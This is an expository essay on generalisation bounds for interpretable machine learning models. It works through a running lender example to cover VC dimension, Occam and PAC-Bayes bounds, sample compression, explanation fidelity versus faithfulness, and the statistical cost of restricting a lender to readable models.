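# The theory of explanation quality and generalisation guarantees in interpretable models

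## What has to be guaranteed, and how it is measured

Interpretable machine learning is the study of models that people can understand. Some of these models are short enough to read, while others need an explanation of their behaviour worked out after training. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model fitted to past examples will also predict well on new ones. Hospitals, lenders and courts have reason to want models that they can understand and that predict well on new cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that European law now sets transparency requirements for high-risk automated systems. The question is whether one model can be readable, come with a correct explanation and have a mathematical guarantee that it will predict well on new data.

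Readability has no agreed definition. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin treats it as specific to each domain rather than giving an all-purpose definition (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). For tables of data, though, she accepts sparsity as a useful measure, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by treating interpretability as a constraint on learning. They take a class of models that someone has designated as interpretable, such as all decision trees (flow charts of yes/no questions) with at most three questions, and analyse that class mathematically.

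### A lender with 10,000 past applicants

Suppose a lender records 20 yes/no features of every applicant, such as whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, rents a home, or has held the same job for two years. The lender also has files on 10,000 past applicants and knows whether each one repaid or defaulted. (A real lender learns this only about people it lent to, which this example ignores.) A classifier is any rule that turns the 20 answers into a prediction, "repay" or "default". There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so the files cover less than one per cent of them.

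The risk of a classifier h is the probability that it errs on a new applicant from the same source as the files:

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y],

where x stands for the applicant's answers and y for the true outcome. The lender cannot compute this number, because nobody knows the distribution that applicants come from. It can compute the training error, R̂(h), which is the share of the 10,000 files on which h is wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference, R(h) − R̂(h).

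The gap between training error and risk can be large. Suppose a lookup table stores all 10,000 files, returns the recorded outcome for any set of answers on file, and otherwise guesses between the two outcomes with equal probability. Its training error is zero if no two files have the same answers but different outcomes. If new applicants are spread evenly over the million possible sets of answers, at least 99% of them get a random guess, so the risk is close to 50%.

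A generalisation bound is a statement that, with a stated probability, the gap is no larger than a given number. The easiest case is a rule that the lender wrote down before opening the files. Its errors on the files are then like the answers in an opinion poll, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, gives

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of files. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.0136. If the rule errs on 12% of the files, the lender can state with 95% confidence that its risk lies between 10.6% and 13.4%.

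That argument fails once the lender uses the files to pick the rule, as every learning algorithm does. Choosing the best of many rules favours those that did well on these 10,000 people by chance. The usual remedy is a bound that holds simultaneously for every rule the algorithm could have chosen, but such a bound grows with the variety of those rules. Once the bound reaches 100% it is vacuous, because no classifier's risk can be higher than that.

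Even when the bound on risk is tight, a model can be much less accurate for some applicants than for others, because risk is an average. A risk of 10% is compatible with an error rate of 40% among one-twentieth of the applicants and 8.4% among the rest. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn about this in *Interpretable machine learning* and ask for accuracy that also stays stable under small changes to the data. The bounds also assume that new applicants come from the same source as the old ones, which would stop being true in a recession. Readability alone does not protect a model against such a shift. In regression tests that included deliberately shifted data, Billa and colleagues found decision trees more prone to lose accuracy than LASSO, a linear method that drives most of its coefficients to zero.

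### Capacity: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Capacity is the general word for the variety of labellings that a set of classifiers can produce. Its oldest measure is the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Let H be a set of classifiers and X a group of applicants, and write H∘X for the different ways in which members of H can label the group. A group of n applicants has 2ⁿ conceivable labellings. If H produces all of them, H shatters X, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest group that H can shatter:

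VCdim(H) = max { |X| : |H∘X| = 2^|X| }.

Four rules can be built from the missed-payment feature alone: always predict repayment, always predict default, predict default only after a missed payment, and predict default only without one. Together they produce all four possible labellings of two applicants, one who missed a payment and one who did not. Among any three applicants, at least two have the same value for this feature, and every rule gives those two the same prediction, so the VC dimension is 2. By the same reasoning, the set of all rules on k fixed features has VC dimension 2ᵏ, which is 8 for three features and 1,048,576 for all twenty.

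Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the bound that makes this number matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap over all of H is at most of the order of

√( (VCdim(H) + log(1/δ)) / m ).

The expression leaves out a constant factor, so it gives only a sense of scale. For the lender's rules on three fixed features, it comes to about 0.033, or three percentage points. For rules on all twenty features, it comes to about 10, which is uninformative because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. A better constant would not help in the second case, because an algorithm that only minimises training error cannot learn from a data set that its candidate rules can shatter.

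VC dimension takes the worst case over all possible groups of applicants, which is often too pessimistic. A set of rules can have a huge VC dimension and still behave tamely on the applicants who actually turn up. Rademacher complexity responds to this by working with the sample at hand. Code "repay" as +1 and "default" as −1, throw away the true outcomes, and give each of the m applicants a random sign σᵢ by tossing a fair coin. Then see how well the best rule in H can match the coin tosses, and average over all the ways the coins could fall:

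Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

The inner average is 1 if a rule matches every sign and 0 if it matches half of them. A single function has Rademacher complexity 0, because any one rule matches half the random signs on average. A class that fits every labelling has complexity 1. The set of all rules on twenty features reaches this maximum on the lender's files, provided no two applicants gave identical answers. A class containing only the two constant rules, "always repay" and "always default", has complexity 1/2 on a sample of two applicants. Half the time the two signs agree and one of the rules matches both, for a score of 1; otherwise both rules score 0. On 10,000 applicants the same class has a complexity of about 0.008, because a long run of random signs almost always splits nearly evenly.

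For these classifiers, a standard theorem bounds the risk by the sum of the training error, the Rademacher complexity and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. A complexity near 1 makes this bound vacuous as well.

### Readable models and explained models

One way a lender can explain a rejection to an applicant is to use a model that is readable as it stands. A decision tree with three questions, for example, is its own explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes this as E(f) = f, where E(f) is the explanation of the model f.

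The other is to train whatever predicts best and explain it afterwards, which gives a post-hoc explanation. The model is then usually a black box, which Rudin uses to mean a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. A common form of post-hoc explanation is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to reproduce the outputs of the complex one. Some surrogates cover all applicants, while others, such as those from the widely used method LIME, imitate the model only in the neighbourhood of one applicant. Other explanations, such as a list of scores for the features that mattered most, make no predictions.

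Fidelity is the number that describes how closely a surrogate g follows the model f. For yes/no outputs the natural choice is the rate of agreement,

Fid(g, f) = P[g(x) = f(x)].

For numerical outputs, researchers often compare the surrogate with a baseline that always predicts the model's average output, so fidelity is negative when the surrogate does worse than that baseline. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a case where this happened by accident. Reading the wrong entry of LIME's output reversed every local surrogate, so each one predicted the model's deviations with the wrong sign. The mistake was caught during development, and an automatic test for it was added.

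Rudin argues that high fidelity is not enough. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so she concludes that nobody can trust its explanations or the black box. Her arithmetic is right, and for the lender it means 1,000 misexplained files, but her conclusion is a little too strong. Anyone who can run both models on an applicant can check whether their outputs agree, and discard the surrogate's explanation where they don't. However, comparing outputs can't show whether the surrogate reaches its answer in the same way as the model.

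An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes or relies on. Suppose the lender's black box predicts default exactly when the applicant has missed a payment, and a surrogate predicts default exactly when the applicant rents. If the answers about missed payments and renting match in 9,600 of the 10,000 files, the surrogate has a fidelity of 96% on those files, even though the black box doesn't use renting at all. For an applicant who rents and has missed a payment, changing only the answer about renting would change the surrogate's prediction but not the black box's. A refused applicant who believed the surrogate would buy a house, apply again and be refused again. The explanation would be just as wrong if the two answers matched in every file and the measured fidelity were 100%.

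Rudin finds the same fault in a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can depend on race even if the model it approximates uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not use race but does not claim to know, and argues that ProPublica's surrogate could not settle the question.

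Usage varies across the field. Subhash and colleagues list faithfulness and fidelity as two names for a single property, an explanation's ability to capture the model's true decision process. The renting example shows why the terms should be kept separate, since fidelity is a measurable rate of agreement and faithfulness concerns how the model works inside.

### Three separate guarantees

A lender relying on an explained model needs assurance that the model predicts well, that the explanation matches the model, and that this match holds for new applicants. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy (how well the model captures the relationships in the data) from descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned). Either can be high when the other is low. For example, the rule "always predict repayment" has a perfect explanation but may predict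 badly.

Conversely, a black box can have an excellent certificate without an explanation. If the lender keeps 2,000 files out of training and tests the finished model on them, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, because those files had no part in choosing the model. With 95% confidence, the model's risk is within about three percentage points of its error on those files, however complicated the model is. Capacity bounds give a guarantee from the training files alone, and they show why a small class of rules is safe to choose from.

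Neither of Murdoch and colleagues' two accuracies guarantees performance on unseen inputs. A surrogate is also fitted to data, so its fidelity on the files used to fit it is optimistic in the same way as training error. A lookup table of the black box's outputs would match the black box on every one of those files but give no output for a new applicant. If the black box's outputs are treated as the labels, the surrogate's rate of disagreement on new applicants is itself a risk, and the same bounds apply to it. These labels are also easy to obtain, because the lender can run the black box on any new application without waiting years to learn whether the borrower repays.

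None of this establishes faithfulness, however, because even agreement on every future applicant is only agreement about outputs. Some explanations carry no information about the decision. Rudin, for example, shows highlighted images from one image classifier that look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A readable model has no separate explanation that must match it, so it avoids both worries about matching and needs only the guarantee that it predicts well.

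### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers have disputed for a decade whether readable models predict well enough. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA with a chart that put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote of what seemed "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Rudin calls the necessity of such a trade-off a myth. She objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no units, and asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network. However, DARPA never presented the chart as a measurement, and the slides label the explainability axis "notional". Rudin's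 claim is also narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it concerns mainly structured data with meaningful features. Her evidence includes a project on electrical failures in New York, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements.

More recent measurements give mixed results on whether interpretable models are less accurate. Billa and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, as strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and colleagues' own comparison, on 216 data sets, tests readable methods only against one another. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found a small but real loss in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above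 a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, and a readable model built as a sum of one curve per feature scored 0.900. Results like these are compatible because, as Fazelpour (2024) puts it in *Disciplining Deliberation*, there is a trade-off only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and whether it does can vary by data set.

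## Why small models come with generalisation bounds

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.36 percentage points for a rule the lender wrote down before opening its files. A lender that picks its rule after looking at the files needs a wider margin. The simplest way to find one is to count the rules it could have picked.

### Counting the candidates

For a single fixed rule h, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the files give a misleading picture:

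P[ |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Now let the lender name a finite class H in advance and choose any of its |H| rules. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact called the union bound. The probability that training error and risk differ by more than ε for at least one rule in H is therefore at most

2|H| exp(−2mε²).

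Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The inequality holds for all the rules at once, so it holds for the one the lender picks, however the lender picks it. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-sided form with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which is enough if the lender worries only that the risk is higher than the training error.

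The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so a class can be very large and still have a useful bound. A full decision tree of depth three has one question at the top, two below it and four below those. Each of the seven questions can be about any of the 20 features, and each of the eight end points can predict repayment or default, so there are at most 20⁷ · 2⁸ such trees, or about 328 billion. Some of these make identical predictions, and the count includes shallower trees because neighbouring end points can share a prediction. The logarithm of 328 billion is 26.5. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, a little less than three times the margin for a single rule. A tree that errs on 12% of the files therefore has a risk between 8.1% and 15.9%, with 95% confidence.

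For a full tree of depth ten, which has 1,023 questions and 1,024 end points, the logarithm rises to about 3,774 and the margin to 0.43. If such a tree errs on 10% of the files, the lender can conclude only that its risk is below 54%, which is also true of a coin toss. The lender would need about 1.25 million files to bring the margin back down to 0.039. Deeper trees can also fit patterns that shallow ones miss, so the margin alone is not enough to compare the two classes.

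A rule that makes no mistakes on the files gets a much better bound. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the standard proof. A rule whose risk is above ε classifies all m files correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−εm). Another union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H with a perfect record has a risk of at most

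(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a tree of depth three, this is 0.3%. However, a lender is unlikely to benefit, because applicants with identical answers often have different outcomes, and no rule can predict all of them correctly.

### Short descriptions and priors

The finite-class bound gives a tree with one question the same margin as a tree with seven. To reward the shorter tree, the lender can divide the permitted failure probability δ unequally. Before opening the files, it assigns each rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows a failure probability of δP(h) for that rule. The total is still at most δ. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states the result, which holds even for an infinite list of rules:

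R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The weights form a prior, which need not express anyone's real beliefs. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but still valid. Giving all the rules in H equal weight recovers the one-sided finite-class bound.

Another way to choose the weights is to write each rule in a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and to give a rule of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Then ln(1/P(h)) is ℓ ln 2, so each extra bit adds about 0.69 under the square root. These bounds are called Occam bounds, after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Goldberg and colleagues describe them as a form of compression. The lender's files contain 210,000 bits (20 answers and one outcome for each applicant), while 39 bits are enough to specify any tree of depth three.

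The same method works for rule lists, which are if-then rules that the lender checks in order: "if the applicant missed a payment, predict default; otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for two years, predict repayment; otherwise, predict default". If each condition is a yes or a no on one feature, there are 40 conditions and, with two predictions, 80 possible rules. A prior that favours short lists could put half of its weight on lists with no rules before the final "otherwise", a quarter on lists with one, an eighth on lists with two, and so on, split equally among lists of the same length. The lender then doesn't have to set a maximum length beforehand. With the lender's 10,000 files, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for a list of three rules, 5.3 for ten and 11.4 for fifty.

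Sparse weights work in much the same way. For example, a scorecard might award a whole number of points from −5 to 5 for each of twenty features and predict default when the total reaches a threshold. If the prior weight halves with every additional feature that scores points, a scorecard that uses five features has a margin of 4.0 percentage points, and one that uses all twenty has a margin of 5.9. The larger margin is still small enough to be useful because coarse weights take few bits to write down.

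PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", extend the idea to a lender that spreads its choice over several rules. After training, the lender settles on a distribution Q, and for each applicant it draws a rule at random from Q. A theorem of McAllester's from 1999, which Akinwande and colleagues use, bounds the average risk by the average training error plus

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) ),

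where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved away from the prior P. If Q puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is close to the Occam bound. Suppose instead that a thousand trees of depth three do equally well on the files and the lender draws from them evenly. With equal prior weights, the divergence falls by ln 1,000 and the margin shrinks from 4.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The gain comes at the expense of readability, because two applicants with identical answers may now face different trees and get different decisions.

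All these bounds depend on a good prior. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that, for most existing PAC-Bayes bounds, the best available guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over rules with different training errors. In one of their examples, with 500 data points, a prior split evenly between a perfect rule and a rule that errs half the time gives a guaranteed risk of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on a single rule with a training error of 10% gives 15.5%, although the first prior has an average training error of 25%. A prior that favours short rule lists therefore helps the lender only if some short list predicts repayment well.

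### Models that a few examples determine

If the lender records income and debt as exact amounts, there are infinitely many possible cut-offs, so it can't count its rules. In 1986 Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a learner can count sets of training examples instead. Their method, sample compression, applies when a few of the examples are enough to reconstruct a rule that fits all of them.

Goldberg and colleagues illustrate this with rectangles. Suppose the applicants who repay are exactly those whose income and debt both lie within certain limits, which form a rectangle on a chart. The lender draws the smallest rectangle that contains everyone on file who repaid. This rectangle classifies all 10,000 applicants correctly, and it can be redrawn from the files of at most four people, the repayers with the lowest income, the highest income, the lowest debt and the highest debt.

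If we choose four positions in the filing cabinet before looking inside, the rectangle that those four files determine does not depend on the other 9,996, so the others test it as fairly as new applicants would. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose up to four files from 10,000. A union bound over all of them shows, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.4%.

The four files can also serve as an explanation. The lender could tell a refused applicant that everyone who repaid had a higher income and, if privacy allows, describe the lowest earner among them. This works because the method of reconstruction is as easy to understand as the examples.

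Researchers have asked since the 1980s how few examples a compression scheme can keep for an arbitrary class. In the preprint *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d additional bits. They credit the result to an AI system working autonomously. The best previous limit grew exponentially with d. But the theorem sets no limit on computing time, and the reconstructed model is a weighted vote among a possibly enormous number of rules, so a small set of examples can determine a model that nobody could read.

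### Small, short and readable

None of the proofs assumes that the models are readable. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the classical guarantees still apply to a small class made up entirely of complicated models. Suppose the lender buys ten neural networks from other banks, all trained without the lender's files, and uses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on those files. The class has ten members, so the margin is 1.7 percentage points, less than half the margin for trees of depth three, even though no one at the lender can read any of the networks.

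The inference works better in the other direction. If readable means short in some fixed language, there can't be many readable models, because there are few short descriptions. But the language has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Suppose an analyst studies the files, adds a feature called "risky customer" that is "yes" for exactly the sets of answers that ended in default, and then fits a tree whose only question is whether the customer is risky. The tree is very short and may fit the files perfectly, but it is equivalent to the lookup table. A valid count of the possible models would have to include a tree for every feature the analyst could have defined.

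A short formula does not guarantee a small capacity either. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α. If each rule predicts default wherever its curve is positive, the class of these rules has infinite VC dimension.

Large neural networks can generalise without being readable, so readability isn't necessary for generalisation either. Wilson applies the Occam bound to a trained network by measuring its training error, compressing the model file and using the compressed size in bits as the description length. For a network that compresses to one kilobyte, the lender's 10,000 files would give a useless margin of 53 percentage points, but ten million files would reduce it to 1.7. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files than small ones, and that researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for models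 with billions of parameters.

His most striking figure comes from a 2022 study by Lotfi and colleagues, who bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Akinwande and colleagues show that this bound relies on a prior fitted to data, and that without such a prior the bound is 58.2%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues have since found that bounds with priors fitted to part of the data are usually close to what one would get by training on that part and testing on the rest. The 16.6% bound is therefore similar to an ordinary test result. But even 58.2% is better than the 90% error of random guessing among ten categories, so a bound can be informative even for a network whose compressed weights people don't read.

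Text prompts show in a different way that a short description of a classifier need not explain it. Akinwande and colleagues studied classifiers built on CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. The user writes one caption for each category, such as "This is a dog", and the classifier picks the category whose caption fits best. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens (words or parts of words), so ten captions of ten tokens each have at most 49,408¹⁰⁰ possible wordings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1,081, less than a third of the figure for trees of depth ten. To tighten the bound further, they used a language model as the prior, which gives more weight to captions that resemble ordinary text.

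On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, classifiers with handwritten captions had a test error of 25.6% and a bound of 31.9%. The best earlier bounds in the comparison for conventionally trained networks were 40.9% with a prior fitted to data and 93.0% without one. The search for captions could not fit random labels on the training images, whereas ordinary network training can. But a classifier with a looser bound could still be more accurate. With 20 CIFAR-10 images per category, a linear classifier on top of CLIP had a test error of 3.8% and a vacuous bound, while captions had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%.

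The caption "This is a dog" is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why a particular photograph counts as a dog. That depends on CLIP's image encoder, whose weights are not included in the description length. The captions don't even have to make sense. When Akinwande and colleagues searched over English words, they found captions with a test error of 3.3% that contained words such as "froggery", "bogusness" and "horsemonger". Applicants can work through a tree with three questions themselves, but a caption can't classify anything without the network that interprets it.

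The bound still holds without the missing weights as long as CLIP was finished before the caption writers saw the training images, just as the lender must choose its features before opening the files for its bound to hold. Akinwande and colleagues could not verify this because CLIP's training data are not public. They also acknowledge that their analysis can't explain why CLIP's features are so useful.

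### What the bounds explain

The dispute over what these bounds explain began with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in 2017. They replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. The same networks predicted well when trained on the true labels. The classical capacity bounds are vacuous for a class that flexible. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term benign interpolation for the puzzle of how a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well on new data.

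Wilson argues that explaining this never required a new theory. A learner can choose from a very large class of models but prefer the simpler ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. He shows that a polynomial of order 150, with heavier penalties on the higher-order terms, behaves like the networks in that it fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise. The Occam bound also distinguishes the two halves of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because a network that has memorised random labels doesn't compress well and gets a vacuous bound, while one that has learned from real labels can get a useful one.

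Sterkenburg and colleagues think that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The classical theorem connects the capacity of a class to generalisation whatever the source of the data, but newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual models, which depends on the encoding. They accept that compression bounds for networks can be non-vacuous, but they object that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be short under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify this by pointing to structure in real-world data, which is an assumption about the world that the theorem doesn't supply. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' result supports the objection, because the guarantee in it depends entirely on whether the prior already favoured good predictors.

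Noise is a further problem for any explanation that relies on a small gap between training error and error on new cases. If even the best possible rule would be wrong about 10% of applicants, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many files the lender collects, and no correct bound on the gap can be smaller. Sterkenburg and colleagues also ask whether Wilson's bound is just the classical practice of trading some fit for simplicity, which an interpolating network does not appear to do.

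These objections concern explanation and don't affect the guarantees. If someone fixes a code in advance and a network has a short description in it, the bound on the network's risk holds whether or not anyone understands why training found such a network. The contrast between classes and individual models is also less sharp than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest. The finite-class bound is an Occam bound with equal weights, so choosing trees of depth three as the class is as much a choice of language as designing a code. A small class does let the lender know its margin before opening the files, 3.9 percentage points for any tree it might choose, whereas with a prior over rule lists of every length it learns the margin only when it sees how long a list the data require. Neither bound can show in advance whether any short list or shallow tree will have a low training error, because that depends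 on how borrowers behave.

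## The statistical cost of allowing only readable models

Small trees have a small gap between training error and risk, but the best small tree may predict worse than the best large one. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple framework for weighing these two effects. Let H be all the models a lender would consider, and let H_I ⊆ H be the ones it counts as readable. The lender chooses the model in H_I with the lowest training error, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation.

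H_I can include large models as well as small ones such as shallow trees. It could consist of the image classifiers whose most influential image regions look sensible to a group of human judges, although nobody could write down a formula for that set. It could even contain black boxes, if the lender counts a model as readable whenever a simple surrogate approximates it well. The members of H are representations, not functions, so a short tree can belong to H_I while a neural network with exactly the same outputs does not.

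H_I may depend on the task, the audience or a separate dataset, but it must not depend on the training data.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Let h* be the rule in a class with the lowest risk, and ĥ the rule with the lowest training error. The lender wants h* but gets ĥ, whose risk is

R(ĥ) = R(h*) + [ R(ĥ) − R(h*) ].

R(h*) is the approximation error, which no amount of data can reduce. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra risk that comes from choosing a rule with limited data. To bound it, add and subtract the two training errors:

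R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [ R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) ] + [ R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*) ] + [ R̂(h*) − R(h*) ].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no rule in the class has a lower training error than ĥ. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between training error and risk in the class, so the estimation error is at most twice that gap. With 95% confidence, the largest gap for trees of depth three and 10,000 files is at most 3.9 percentage points, so the lender's tree is at most 7.8 points worse than the best tree of that depth.

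Moving from H to H_I can't lower the approximation error, because the best rule in a subset is no better than the best rule in the whole set. It also can't raise the largest gap, but it can raise the estimation error, because the gap only sets an upper limit on that error. Suppose H contains one perfect rule and the others are all much worse, so a few files are enough to find the perfect one. If that rule is unreadable, the lender may have to choose between two readable rules with risks of 10% and 11%, and with so few files it will often pick the worse one.

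### When the restriction hurts, makes no difference or helps

Allowing only readable models lowers accuracy if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls, and improves accuracy if it rises by less. If the lender has far more files than the capacity of H requires, there is little estimation error to remove. The restriction then lowers accuracy if the best readable rule is clearly worse than the best rule overall, and makes almost no difference if the two are about equally good. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that experiments on credit data from the scoring company FICO showed no trade-off between readability and accuracy.

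When the lender has fewer files, allowing only readable models can help, because a smaller class gives the lender fewer chances to pick a rule that did well by luck. If this gain exceeds the rise in approximation error, the readable model predicts better than the unrestricted one.

Whether the lender has too few files depends on the applicants as well as on H. Suppose the lender can use any rule on twenty features, a class whose VC dimension is over a million, but every applicant gives one of the same 50 sets of answers. The rules can then classify the applicants in only 2⁵⁰ different ways. The margin is 4.4 percentage points, close to the 3.9 for trees of depth three, so restricting the lender to shallow trees would help very little.

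All of this assumes the lender can find the rule with the lowest training error. In practice, a search may stop at a worse rule, and Dziugaite and colleagues call the gap optimisation error. In their example with short logical formulas, requiring a readable form makes the search infeasible even though it doesn't raise the approximation error.

### Shallow trees against deep ones

Suppose the best tree of depth three has a risk of 8% and the best tree of depth ten has a risk of 5%. For each class, with 95% confidence, the risk of the lender's chosen tree is at most the best tree's risk plus twice the finite-class margin.

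| Training examples | Guaranteed risk, depth 3 | Guaranteed risk, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 91.9% |
| 1 million | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| 100 million | 8.1% | 5.9% |

The deep trees have a better guarantee than the shallow trees only when the lender has more than about 7 million files.

However, these are upper bounds, and comparing them does not show which tree has the lower risk. At 10,000 files, the risk of the chosen shallow tree is between 8% and 15.8%, and the risk of the chosen deep tree is between 5% and 91.9%, so the deep tree could easily be better.

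The crossing point also depends on how careful the proof is. The best rule h* doesn't depend on the files, so the proof can use the margin for a single rule to bound its training error, instead of the margin for the whole class. This lowers the crossing point from 7 million files to 1.7 million for the same trees and applicants.

No tree of depth three can have a risk below 8%, so the bounds do show that the deep tree is better once the guarantee for deep trees falls below 8%. With the more careful proof, this happens at about 2.2 million files.

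A real lender would not know the figures of 8% and 5%. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this an asymmetry in the theory, which covers estimation error but can't show beforehand which class has a low approximation error. Once learning begins, though, the lender can spread the permitted failure probability over several depths, as in an Occam bound, and choose the depth with the best guarantee after seeing the training errors. It can also compare the two trees on files kept out of training.

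### Fast rates

The margins so far shrink in proportion to √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that relying on this rate can make restriction look better than it is. If a class contains a rule that makes almost no errors, the class's estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/m. If H contains such a rule but H_I does not, restricting the choice to H_I lowers C but also loses the fast rate.

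Suppose some tree of depth ten makes no mistakes. With a million files, the bound for rules that make no errors on the sample then puts the risk of the chosen deep tree below 0.4%. Trees of depth three form a far smaller class, but their allowance for estimation error is 0.8 percentage points. If the best shallow tree still has a risk of 8%, the deep trees have the better guarantee from about 30,000 files onward, instead of 7 million.

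A lender that must choose a member of H_I may lose further accuracy because it can't use a vote among several members. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) describes the known results. When a class of VC dimension d contains a perfect rule, learners that must pick from the class can guarantee a risk of the order of d log(m/d)/m, while learners free to combine rules can achieve d/m. When the class need not contain a perfect rule, picking the member with the lowest training error is as good as any method in the worst case.

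Hanneke (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, refines this by accounting for τ, the risk of the best rule in the class. Any learner that must pick from the class is then worse than the best possible method by a factor of √ln(1/τ). This factor is about 1.6 when the best risk is 8% and 2.6 when it is 0.1%, so the loss is modest. The restriction matters for readability because a learner free to go outside the class could return a vote among a hundred short trees, which is much harder to follow than one short tree.

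### Decision trees fitted to additive data

The approximation error in the tree example was an assumption. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove that a popular kind of readable model is badly suited to a simple kind of data. Suppose the lender wants to predict how much money it will lose on each loan from exact amounts such as income, debt and age. The data are additive if the expected loss is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

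f(x) = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_d(x_d).

Only s of the d features matter. Each relevant curve is smooth and rises or falls steadily over at least part of its range. Random noise of constant variance is added to the total. The features can be correlated.

The theorem covers trees that split on one feature at a time and predict the average outcome of the training examples in each leaf (an end point of the tree). It assumes that one sample determines the splits and a separate sample of n examples supplies the averages, which the literature calls an honest tree. It also requires every leaf to be large enough that at least one of the n examples should fall into it. Tan and colleagues show that the expected squared error of such a tree can't shrink faster than

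n^(−2/(s+2)),

even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. For the average in a leaf to be accurate, f must be nearly constant there, so the leaf must be narrow in all s relevant directions. If its width is w in each direction, the variation inside it contributes a squared error of about w². Covering the space takes about 1/wˢ such leaves, so each leaf gets about n·wˢ of the n examples, and noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(n·wˢ). Narrower leaves reduce the first error and increase the second. The two errors balance when w is about n^(−1/(s+2)), which gives the rate in the theorem.

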